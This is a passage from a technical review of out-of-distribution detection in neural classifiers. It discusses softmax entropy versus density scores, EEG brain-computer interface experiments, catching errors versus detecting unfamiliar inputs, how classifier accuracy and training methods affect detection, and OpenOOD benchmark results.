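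Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on the clear and ambiguous digits together and used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. Softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be, but for clothing it ranged from low to high. They say this score cannot distinguish clothing from familiar images, which seems too strong given the 84% AUROC that Pearce and colleagues cite from the same work. Still, many pictures of clothing had lower entropy than ambiguous digits.

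The features of one of these networks, a ResNet-18 trained with a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input, did contain the missing information. A density score computed from those features separated clothing from digits without overlap. It did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so it measured something different from the classifier's uncertainty.

Entropy has this problem because the training data determine the right output for an ambiguous digit but not for a shoe. If a digit could equally well be a 4 or a 9, training pushes every network towards a probability of 0.5 for each. If one network gives a shoe a probability of 1 of being a 4 and another gives it a probability of 1 of being a 9, their average prediction has the same entropy as for the digit, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example. But the entropy of a single network's prediction is $\log 2$ for the digit and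 0 for the shoe, so the shoe looks more familiar by this measure.

Mukhoti and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two inputs have about the same total entropy under an ensemble but one has clearly higher mutual information, at least one network in the ensemble must give the input with higher mutual information a lower entropy than the other. Someone who trains a single network cannot tell in advance whether it will get the order wrong.

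They also explain why standard benchmarks had hidden the problem. If aleatoric uncertainty is known to be small, total entropy is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty. Datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so entropy looks like a better detector than it would be on more ambiguous data. The supplement to the published version, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, 2023), gives a non-exhaustive list of recent papers that used entropy or confidence to detect OOD inputs without examining this confusion.

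### Brain signals

Ambiguity is unavoidable in recordings of brain activity. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) studies brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which translate brain activity into commands for a device. For example, a person imagines moving a hand, and a classifier identifies the movement from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp. These signals are weak and noisy. If the person does something the classifier has not learned, the device should do nothing.

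Each dataset has four classes, so they trained a network on three of them and tested whether it was more uncertain about the fourth. They repeated this for every class and every person, training a new network each time because the signals differ between people. The test data contained equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar trials.

They used three datasets:

- BNCI2014 has nine people, who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue, with 144 trials per class.
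- Schirrmeister2017 has 12 people, who actually tapped the fingers of their left or right hand, clenched their toes or rested, with 120 trials per class.
- Stieger2021 has 62 people, who imagined opening and closing their left hand, right hand or both hands, or rested, with 450 trials per class.

They compared seven methods. Five were softmax, the energy score, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, an ensemble of five networks, and the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues (DDU). The other two use distances in feature space, either to the centre of each class (DUQ) or to nearby training examples (d-KNN). The table gives the median AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar class. The first row instead gives the AUROC for telling the known classes apart, which measures how well the networks perform their own task.

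| | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (AUROC) | 0.837 | 0.958 | 0.912 |
| Detection, softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Detection, energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Detection, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Detection, ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Detection, DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| Detection, DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |
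| Detection, d-KNN | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Rank correlation of task performance with softmax detection | 0.584 | 0.367 | 0.771 |

Most of these results are far below those on image datasets, and in some runs the AUROC was below 0.5, so familiar signals had the higher uncertainty. Mulder and colleagues attribute this to the high uncertainty inherent in classifying EEG signals. They had expected DDU to benefit from its separate treatment of ambiguity, but it performed at about chance. Overall, Monte Carlo dropout did significantly better than every other method. (A sentence in their appendix gives first place to softmax, but the figures beside it support Monte Carlo dropout.)

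The correlations in the last row support the idea that hard tasks impair detection. Within each dataset, softmax tended to detect the unfamiliar movement better in runs where the network was better at telling the known movements apart. Of the seven methods, all but DDU and DUQ showed this pattern in all three datasets. The published row for DUQ on Stieger2021 lists a correlation of 0.919 and a task performance of 0.003, but these values are almost certainly in the wrong columns. A correlation of 0.003 would fit the reported p-value of 0.919.

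However, the correlations compare different people and different sets of classes, so they do not show that a better classifier for the same person would detect unfamiliar movements better. Some people may have clearer signals, which would make it easier both to classify known movements and to detect unfamiliar ones.

### Why an easy task is not enough

The same pattern does not hold between datasets. Networks performed their task best on Schirrmeister2017, but the median AUROC of softmax detection there was only 0.545, almost the same as on BNCI2014, where task performance was worst. A network that separates the known classes well is uncertain about fewer familiar inputs, but it can still be confident about unfamiliar ones.

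Softmax results also varied more on Schirrmeister2017, where the middle half covered a range of 0.230, than on BNCI2014, where it covered 0.089. Given the stated data split, each Schirrmeister2017 run had about 54 familiar and 54 unfamiliar test trials. If the true AUROC had been the same in every run, chance alone would have produced a range of only about 0.08, so detection did vary between people and classes. If the results were roughly symmetric around the median, the middle half ran from about 0.43 to 0.66. Softmax would then have worked moderately well in some runs but ranked most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar trials in the wrong order in others.

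Mulder and colleagues suggest that the recording equipment was partly responsible. Only 44 of the 128 channels in Schirrmeister2017 covered the part of the brain that controls movement, so the others may have added noise. But any such noise did not prevent the networks from telling the known movements apart. The unfamiliar movements were also detectable to some extent, since Monte Carlo dropout reached a median AUROC of 0.737 using the same trained networks as softmax. The networks must therefore have contained information about unfamiliarity that a single softmax output did not capture.

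Detection also depends on which class is left out. On Stieger2021, rest and two-handed movements were easier to detect as unfamiliar than movements of either hand alone. On Schirrmeister2017, rest was easier to detect than left-hand movements, although the ranking of classes varied with the method. Mulder and colleagues point out that signals from the left and right hands are roughly mirror images of each other. Leaving out the left hand should therefore make the remaining task easier, because it removes the class most similar to the right hand, but that similarity also makes the left hand harder to detect as unfamiliar. This may be one reason good task performance and poor detection occur together, but Mulder and colleagues did not test it directly.

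Reducing the number of known classes from three to two did not have a consistent effect either. On Stieger2021, the energy score, the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout were significantly better with three classes, while on Schirrmeister2017 the energy score was significantly better with two. On BNCI2014, no method differed significantly. Stieger2021 also had about three to four times as many trials per class as the other datasets, which could explain some of its better detection. We cannot separate these causes with only three datasets that differ in so many ways.

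In the earlier text example, the language model BART also detected unfamiliar inputs poorly on an easy task, accepting nearly all sentence pairs from image captions. It classified 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs correctly, so ambiguity among them cannot have been the main problem.

### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Flagging a hard familiar input can be useful if the purpose is to prevent wrong answers, although so far we have counted every flagged familiar input as a false alarm. For example, if a brain-computer interface can't determine whether someone is imagining a left-hand or right-hand movement, it should probably do nothing, even though it was trained on both movements.

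Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety monitors should be judged by how well they catch errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and out-of-model-scope detection as the task of flagging all other inputs. Whether an input is out of scope, unlike whether it is OOD, depends on the particular model, since two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes.

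Detecting OOD inputs and detecting wrong answers both require rejecting inputs from new classes, because any answer the classifier gives for them is wrong. But detecting wrong answers also requires rejecting the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier with 60% accuracy on familiar inputs receives 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the unfamiliar inputs and accepts all the familiar ones, so 40 of the 100 accepted answers are wrong. On a harder task, where the classifier is less accurate, even more of the accepted answers would be wrong.

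The goals also differ under covariate shift. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a moderate level and to 37.9% at the strongest level. The images don't become OOD at any obvious brightness level, and rejecting all the moderately brightened ones would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevents.

They tested six monitors in 54 combinations of datasets and networks, covering new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. They concluded that very good OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by OOD detection does not identify the best one for catching errors. Removing misclassified examples from the data used to fit a monitor also made it better at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies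 such monitors to vision-based aircraft landing, likewise treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

This changes how we should judge softmax confidence, but only in part. The probability that the classifier's answer is correct is the product of two factors:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid x) = p(\text{ID} \mid x)\; \max_k p(y = k \mid x, \text{ID})$$

The formula assumes that the classifier chooses the most probable label and that every answer for an OOD input is wrong. Softmax confidence estimates only the second factor. For a digit that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the factors are about 1 and 0.5, so confidence correctly indicates a 50% chance of error. For a shoe that the network labels as a 4, the first factor is close to 0, but confidence may still be 0.99. If the aim is to catch errors rather than to detect OOD inputs, only the high confidence on the shoe is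 a fault.

Each factor in the product could have its own score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their system accepts a prediction only if an OOD score passes one threshold, indicating that the input is familiar, and softmax confidence passes another, indicating that the label is right. They calculated the share of accepted predictions that were errors, counting both misclassified familiar images and accepted OOD images, and averaged it over different acceptance rates for familiar images. The table compares softmax confidence alone with the best combination for each test.

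| Familiar images | OOD images | Wrong predictions, softmax confidence alone | Wrong predictions, best pair of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Near | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | Far | 9.8% | 7.7% |

The second score helped more with far OOD images than with near ones, for which softmax confidence was already among the best single scores. The near and far rows are not directly comparable because the error rate also depends on how many OOD images each test contains.

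These figures overstate the benefit of a second score. Li, Sha and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the test data, and with thresholds chosen that way, a system with two scores can never do worse than a system with one, because the second threshold can be set low enough to accept everything. In a more realistic test, they chose the thresholds using CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then tested them with MNIST digits as the OOD data. They measured performance with F1, which is higher when a system accepts many correct predictions and few wrong ones. Softmax confidence alone scored 24.4, an OOD score called ReAct scored 24.9, and the two together scored 26.0. Choosing the thresholds on the test data would have raised the combined result to 31.9, a larger improvement than the one from adding a second score.

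Even if flagging every likely error is the right first step, the next step can depend on why the classifier is uncertain. In active learning, for example, a system chooses which images people should label for further training. The classifier can learn something new from an unfamiliar kind of image but learns little from an ambiguous one.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. They started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five that a score rated most uncertain. With softmax entropy, accuracy never rose above about 50%. With their density score, it reached 70% after 240 labels. Entropy was also slower on a pool of clear digits, but it did reach 90% accuracy there, after 245 labels compared with 160 for the density score. The mostly ambiguous pool was an extreme case, and entropy probably used most of the labels on images that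 would stay ambiguous however much the model was trained.

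## Does a more accurate classifier detect unknown classes better?

Among similar networks trained on the same known classes, the more accurate ones usually detect unknown classes better. However, some training methods raise accuracy but make detection worse.

### The correlation across small benchmarks

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unknown classes, even though a more accurate classifier might have specialised in the known classes at the expense of everything else. They trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in a dataset and used other classes as the unknown ones. They split MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 each into six known and four unknown classes, and TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, into 20 known and 180 unknown. In another test, the known classes were four from CIFAR-10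 and the unknown ones came from CIFAR-100.

They repeated each test with five different choices of known classes and three methods. The methods were softmax confidence and two versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns a point in feature space for each class to represent everything outside that class. Across all these tests, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95.

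This correlation does not show that improving a classifier improves detection, because the datasets differ as well as the classifiers. Accuracy and AUROC are both higher on MNIST than on TinyImageNet because MNIST is easier. Suppose two networks have accuracies of 98% and 99% on an easy dataset, with AUROCs of 99% and 98%. Two others have accuracies of 60% and 65% on a hard dataset, with AUROCs of 65% and 60%. On each dataset the more accurate network is the worse detector, yet the correlation across all four is 0.98. To find out whether accuracy helps, we need to compare classifiers on the same task.

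### Easy and hard unknown classes

Vaze and colleagues made such a comparison on ImageNet as part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts unknown classes by how similar they are to the known ones. The known classes are the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the unknown classes come from ImageNet-21K-P, which has about 11,000 classes and is a cleaned-up version of the larger ImageNet collection.

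ImageNet's classes form a tree, in which "elephant" lies below "mammal" and "mammal" below "vertebrate". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them. For each candidate class, the researchers added up its distances to all 1,000 known classes. They sorted the candidates by this total and chose 1,000 "Hard" classes, which are close to the known ones, and 1,000 "Easy" classes, which are far from them.

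A total distance can hide a close resemblance to one known class. A candidate at distances of 2, 10 and 10 from three known classes has a total of 22. A candidate at a distance of 6 from each has a total of 18 and counts as harder, although the first candidate is much closer to one of the classes.

The benchmark also includes birds, cars and aircraft. People had labelled the bird photographs for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The researchers compared how often each attribute occurs in each species, then ranked the unknown species by their similarity to the closest known one. For aircraft, they used the manufacturer, family and variant. A Hard aircraft is a different variant from the same family as a known one, while an Easy aircraft comes from a manufacturer with no known classes.

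Unknown classes were harder to detect when they were more similar to the training classes. With the maximum logit as the score, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 78.7% for Easy classes and 72.8% for Hard ones. For birds, the AUROC was 88.3% for Easy species and 79.3% for the rest. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

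### Comparing classifiers on one task

On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues tested several families of networks, including convolutional ones (VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet), the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for Hard classes and 0.63 for Easy ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was 0.99 for Hard and 1.00 for Easy. For four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.97.

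Dataset difficulty cannot explain these correlations, since every network in a comparison had the same task. The ResNet results are therefore better evidence that accuracy and detection improve together than the 0.95 correlation is. However, networks in one family differ mainly in size, so detection might improve because the networks are larger, and other ways of raising accuracy might not have the same benefit. A correlation of 1.00 also means that the results lie almost exactly on a line, but it does not measure how much detection improves for each point of accuracy.

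Changes to training give more direct evidence. Vaze and colleagues improved the training of one small network on TinyImageNet, using the maximum logit as the score. Training for longer, with a better learning-rate schedule and more varied alterations of the images, raised accuracy from 64.3% to 82.5% and AUROC from 69.6% to 78.2%. They then increased the learning rate gradually at the start of training and added label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Accuracy rose by another 1.7 points and AUROC by another 4.8. Most of that last AUROC gain probably did not come from higher accuracy, since the earlier changes had raised AUROC by less than half a point per point of accuracy.

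Better training alone made the plain baseline perform as well as specialised methods. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six small benchmarks and the mean across all six. ARPL + CS is the version of ARPL that also trains on generated examples of unknown inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, as published earlier | 67.7% | 57.7% | 79.0% |
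| ARPL + CS, as published earlier | 91.0% | 78.2% | 93.0% |
| Softmax confidence, better training | 90.1% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6% | 83.0% | 94.6% |
| ARPL + CS, better training | 93.9% | 82.5% | 94.5% |

The maximum logit beat the best published results on four of the six benchmarks. When both had better training, it led ARPL + CS by only 0.03 points before rounding. Of its 15.6-point advantage over the published baseline, 13.9 points came from training and only 1.7 from replacing softmax confidence. The published baseline was unusually weak because its networks had trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues trained their simplest TinyImageNet network for 100 epochs, and its softmax confidence reached 68.9%. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods came from comparing them with a poorly trained classifier.

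### The explanation from calibration

Vaze and colleagues attribute the correlation to calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. With unlimited training data, the classifier that minimizes cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated. They assume that a classifier with lower test error is closer to this minimum and therefore better calibrated. Its low confidence should then be a more reliable sign of an error. Any answer for an unknown class is an error, so they expect low confidence to be a better sign of an unknown class too.

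The last step does not follow, because calibration is defined only on known inputs. We could change a classifier's output on every airplane without affecting its calibration on cats and dogs. In the earlier model with two normally distributed classes, the ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated. Yet when the unknown inputs lie on the far side of a known class, it is more confident on the unknown input in almost every pair of one known and one unknown input.

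Calibration does not determine how a classifier ranks inputs, even known ones. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot rank inputs because they all get the same confidence. Temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration without changing how inputs rank by maximum logit.

Vaze and colleagues offer a second explanation, which involves unknown inputs. As they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, the final-layer features of known images grew much longer than those of unknown ones. Longer features reduce the loss when the network is right but increase it when the network is wrong, so training keeps features short for images that are hard to classify. If the network treats unknown images like hard ones, a stronger classifier will produce a larger difference in feature length between known and unknown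 images. These short features resemble the weak responses that Pearce and colleagues described, and the explanation has the same weakness, since unknown images do not have shorter features in every network.

### Training methods that raise accuracy and harm detection

A larger comparison shows that the correlation depends on how the networks were trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. It tested 21 scores on eight OOD datasets, from the Hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark to digits, clothing and artificial images.

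The average AUROC first rose with accuracy and then fell. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 for networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. It was −0.08 for more accurate networks and 0.04 for all networks together.

Most networks in the rising part were trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead them. Stronger alterations lowered both accuracy and detection. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 54.6% and the average AUROC was about 71%. The rise may therefore reflect adversarial training rather than a general benefit of accuracy.

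The correlation of −0.08 also understates the fall. Krumpl and colleagues calculated it from the separate results for each network, score and group of OOD data, so differences between scores and datasets hide much of the effect of training. If we first average the results for each network, the rank correlation among the 26 networks above 76.2% accuracy is about −0.54. But these networks are not a random sample of training methods, and their results vary widely at the same accuracy.

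| Training method | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image alterations) | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| AugMix (mixtures of altered versions of one image) | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp (blends of two images and their labels) | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix (part of one image pasted into another, with mixed labels) | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A1 (a combined recipe) | 80.1% | 84.7% |
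| timm A1h (a variant of A1) | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 (a combined recipe) | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The network in the first row is from the adversarial group, but its alterations had zero strength, so it was effectively trained in the ordinary way. Compared with it, AutoAugment and AugMix slightly improved both accuracy and detection. MixUp reached the same accuracy as AugMix, but its AUROC was more than five points lower. The two timm recipes had nearly equal accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by nine points. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't itself harm detection, but some ways of achieving it do.

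To find out why, Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four networks. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 made the features shorter and less varied, with the largest effect in TorchVision 2. The maximum logits of known and OOD images also overlapped more. The FPR@95 of the maximum logit rose from 30.6% for the original network to 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2. This fits the feature-length explanation, because a method that shortens the features of known images can remove the difference that the maximum logit uses to detect OOD images. But these are observations of only four networks, and the researchers did not vary feature length on its own to test its effect.

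It is less clear whether label smoothing is harmful. TorchVision 2 combines it with MixUp, CutMix, stronger image alterations and averaging of the network's weights, so we cannot tell how much of the damage it causes. On TinyImageNet, the training that included label smoothing improved detection. When Vaze and colleagues tuned its strength on the other small benchmarks, accuracy was highest with no smoothing.

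The 56 networks give only weak support to the calibration explanation. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, had a rank correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, and this came mostly from the adversarially trained networks. The two worst-calibrated networks, TorchVision 2 and timm A1h, were poor detectors, but good calibration did not ensure good detection. Two other timm recipes, C2 and D, both had accuracies of about 80% and nearly equal AUROCs (about 83.4% and 83.5%), although their calibration errors were 15.9% and 3.0%.

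### Which scores benefit from accuracy?

Accuracy matters most for scores that are also good at finding the classifier's own mistakes. Let $a$ be the accuracy on known inputs. The AUROC is then a weighted average over correctly and wrongly classified known inputs:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Krumpl and colleagues found that softmax confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified known images with an average AUROC of 90.7%, and from misclassified ones with an average of 67.7%. If training changed only the share of known images that were misclassified, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would raise the overall AUROC from 81.5% to 86.1%. For GRAM, a score based on relationships between features at many layers, both averages were 89.7%, so the same change in accuracy would not affect the overall AUROC.

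This benefit is small compared with the harm from some training methods. At 0.23 points of AUROC per point of accuracy, the five points of accuracy that separate TorchVision 2 from ordinary training would raise AUROC by only about 1.2 points. Training also changes detection within each group of known images. In the 56 networks, both AUROCs rose and then fell as accuracy increased, so a change in the share of mistakes cannot be the whole explanation.

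The pattern differed considerably between scores:

- Below the original network's accuracy, detection improved steeply with accuracy for softmax confidence and for GEN, which is also computed from the softmax probabilities. It improved more slowly for scores based on distances in feature space.
- Above that accuracy, detection fell sharply for ReAct and SCALE, which adjust the final-layer features before computing a score. It hardly fell for GEN or GRAM, and did not fall for KLM, which compares the output probabilities with the typical ones for each class.

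The evidence that more accurate classifiers detect unknown classes better is therefore strongest for softmax confidence and the maximum logit in networks with fairly ordinary training. Krumpl and colleagues cite an earlier study by Galil and colleagues that also found this correlation for softmax confidence across many pretrained networks, and the brain-signal results for softmax are consistent with this. With ReAct or SCALE, a more accurate network can easily be worse at detecting unknown classes.

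Across all tests, the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of network and score for 21%. The training method alone accounted for 10%, and the score alone for 7%. So most of the influence of training depended on the score used with it. The detailed results cover only ResNet-50, although a preliminary test on vision transformers agreed with the main findings.

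Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied the same dependence with more network designs and known tasks. They trained networks with three methods that differ in their loss or in an added confidence-estimating component. They measured how often a system's accepted predictions are wrong, rather than AUROC. Softmax-type scores were best at finding misclassified known images in both convolutional networks and transformers. In convolutional networks, the best scores for near OOD images used the margin between classes, but scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for more distant images. In fine-tuned transformers, the best scores mainly measured how poorly the typical directions of the training features could reconstruct an input's features.

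The ranking of scores was still related to neural collapse after they controlled for performance on known images, so accuracy does not explain the whole relationship. They also used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. Their predictor learned from one convolutional design, VGG-13, and worked on another, ResNet-18. The shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible result by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. But this calculation uses the best score on each shortlist, which a user would not be able to identify. A list of several scores also has an advantage over a single score even if the choice is no better informed.

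### Networks that have already seen the unknown classes

Pre-training can also create a correlation between accuracy and detection. It can raise accuracy on the known classes, and if the pre-training images include the "unknown" classes, the network may already have features that distinguish them. The more accurate network may therefore detect unknown classes better only because it was pre-trained on them.

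This affects some of the ImageNet results from 2021. Vaze and colleagues used a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains both the Easy and the Hard unknown classes. They noted that the transformer departed from the overall trend and had benefited from this pre-training. The earlier comparison of 54 classifiers by Li and colleagues has the same problem.

Whether this is a fault depends on the test's purpose. Someone deploying a detector may benefit from pre-training on anything the system might later encounter. But such a test cannot show how well the detector would handle a class new to the whole system, or whether higher accuracy caused the better detection.

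The ResNet comparison largely avoids this problem. So does the study of 56 networks, which Krumpl and colleagues restricted to networks trained only on ImageNet for this reason. For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues avoided the usual pre-training on ImageNet because ImageNet's classes overlap with those in the test. They started from a network trained without labels on Places, a collection of scene photographs.

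## What do benchmarks built from natural-image datasets show?

Most of the evidence on OOD detection comes from benchmarks with the same basic design. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset of photographs, then compute an uncertainty score for test images from that dataset and for images from other datasets. They report how well the score separates the two groups, usually as an AUROC. The result depends on the network, the score and, often most of all, the choice of datasets.

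### The OpenOOD benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 because earlier studies had used different datasets and sometimes flawed procedures, which made their results hard to compare. Some researchers, for example, had tuned a detector on the same OOD images they tested it on. OpenOOD sets aside OOD images from classes that do not appear in the test and uses them for tuning. Its public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers 40 methods and six benchmarks.

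Four of the six benchmarks test only for new classes. Their known classes come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 (a selection of 200 ImageNet classes) and the full ImageNet. For each CIFAR dataset, the near OOD images come from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For both ImageNet versions, the near images come from the Hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and from NINCO, a hand-checked collection. The far images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.

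The table compares softmax confidence with the best of the other scores that Zhang and colleagues computed from the same trained networks. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results are averages over three ResNet-18s, and the ImageNet results come from one ResNet-50.

| Known classes | Accuracy | OOD group | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | Near | 88.0% | 90.6% (KNN) |
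| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | Far | 90.7% | 93.5% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | Near | 80.3% | 81.1% (maximum logit) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | Far | 77.8% | 82.9% (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | Near | 83.3% | 83.7% (temperature scaling) |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | Far | 90.1% | 93.9% (ASH) |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | Near | 76.0% | 78.2% (ASH) |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | Far | 85.2% | 95.7% (ASH) |

KNN uses the distance to nearby training examples, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. ViM combines features with logits, while ASH removes some of the final-layer activations and rescales the rest before computing a score.

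The best alternative score beat softmax confidence by 0.4 to 2.6 points on near OOD images and by 2.8 to 10.5 points on far ones. These gains are optimistic because the best score for each row in the last column was chosen using the test results, and six different scores are best in at least one row. ASH had the highest AUROC in both ImageNet rows, but on near OOD images for CIFAR-10 it reached only 75.3%, almost 13 points below softmax confidence.

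The choice of OOD images affects the comparison most clearly on ImageNet, where 14 of the 18 other scores with results there beat softmax confidence on far OOD images but only 6 did on near ones. Zhang and colleagues noticed that progress had been slower on near OOD images, and suggested that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far ones.

More recent results show little change. *RankOOD* (2026) compares about 35 methods on the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 benchmarks. The paper's method trains a network to rank all the known classes in a typical order and flags inputs that break this order. Among the methods that train without OOD images, this method had the highest average AUROC on near-OOD images, at 85.4%, compared with 83.9% for softmax confidence, the baseline from 2016.

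### How much depends on the OOD dataset

For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mukhoti and colleagues, the AUROC of softmax confidence was about five points higher on house numbers, a far OOD set, than on CIFAR-100, a near one. The range is wider for ImageNet-200. The next table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence on each OOD dataset and the highest AUROC of any method in the comparison by *RankOOD*. (The paper labels these known classes "TinyImageNet", but its baseline figures are those of ImageNet-200.)

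| OOD images | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 80.4% | 82.6% (RankOOD) |
| NINCO | 86.3% | 88.0% (RankOOD) |
| Textures | 88.4% | 95.3% (KNN) |
| OpenImage-O | 89.2% | 91.8% (ASH) |
| iNaturalist | 92.8% | 96.3% (LogitNorm) |

The AUROC of softmax confidence varies by 12.4 points across OOD datasets. Replacing softmax confidence with the best method for each dataset raises AUROC by 6.9 points on Textures and by 1.7 to 3.5 points on the others. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their own datasets for *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* and likewise found that the choice of OOD data affected results more than the choice of detection method.

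The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty. For CIFAR-100, softmax confidence did worse on the far images than on the near ones. For ImageNet, near images are harder by definition, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by difficulty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead sorted OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by the distance between datasets, measured using the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Images of house numbers were mid for both CIFAR datasets but far for Tiny ImageNet, so the same OOD images can be nearer to one set of known classes than to another.

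### A few distinct classes or many similar ones

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a fairly clean comparison of tasks. Each has 50,000 small training photographs, and Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network on both and used the same far OOD datasets. The far AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 90.7% with CIFAR-10's ten broad classes to 77.8% with CIFAR-100's 100 more similar ones. The near AUROC fell from 88.0% to 80.3%, although the near datasets differed slightly.

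Part of the drop comes from known images that the classifier gets wrong, since these tend to have low confidence. The ImageNet results of Krumpl and colleagues implied that these errors lower AUROC by about 0.23 points for each point of accuracy lost. At that rate, the 18-point difference in accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 would account for about four points, or roughly a third of the drop on far images. This estimate is rough because the CIFAR networks and images are much smaller than those used for ImageNet. The rest of the drop could come from lower confidence on correctly classified images, higher confidence on OOD images, or both. Class similarity may not be the only cause, since CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

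Softmax confidence again did worse with more classes. On the same OOD datasets, its AUROC was lower for the full ImageNet than for ImageNet-200, falling from 83.3% to 76.0% on near-OOD data and from 90.1% to 85.2% on far-OOD data, even though the full ImageNet classifier was a larger network. But a large number of classes does not by itself make detection poor. The full ImageNet classifier had ten times as many classes as the CIFAR-100 classifier and about the same accuracy, yet its far-OOD AUROC was more than seven points higher. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 benchmarks use different images, so this difference has no single clear explanation.

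### Differences that have nothing to do with new classes

A high AUROC may only mean that the two datasets look different. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) point out that simple image statistics are enough to separate CIFAR-10 from noise, scenes or house numbers, and report that trivial baselines did reasonably well on the benchmarks of the time. Even two collections of object photographs differ in how people selected, cropped and compressed the images, and a detector can pick up these differences without recognising any new class. Zhang and colleagues left some older OOD datasets out of OpenOOD, including resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN, because they contain obvious artefacts.

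The CIFAR-100 results contain two striking examples. FPR@95 here is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when a detector catches 95% of the OOD images, so random guessing would give 95%. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several network layers, and GRAM, described earlier, also uses many layers.

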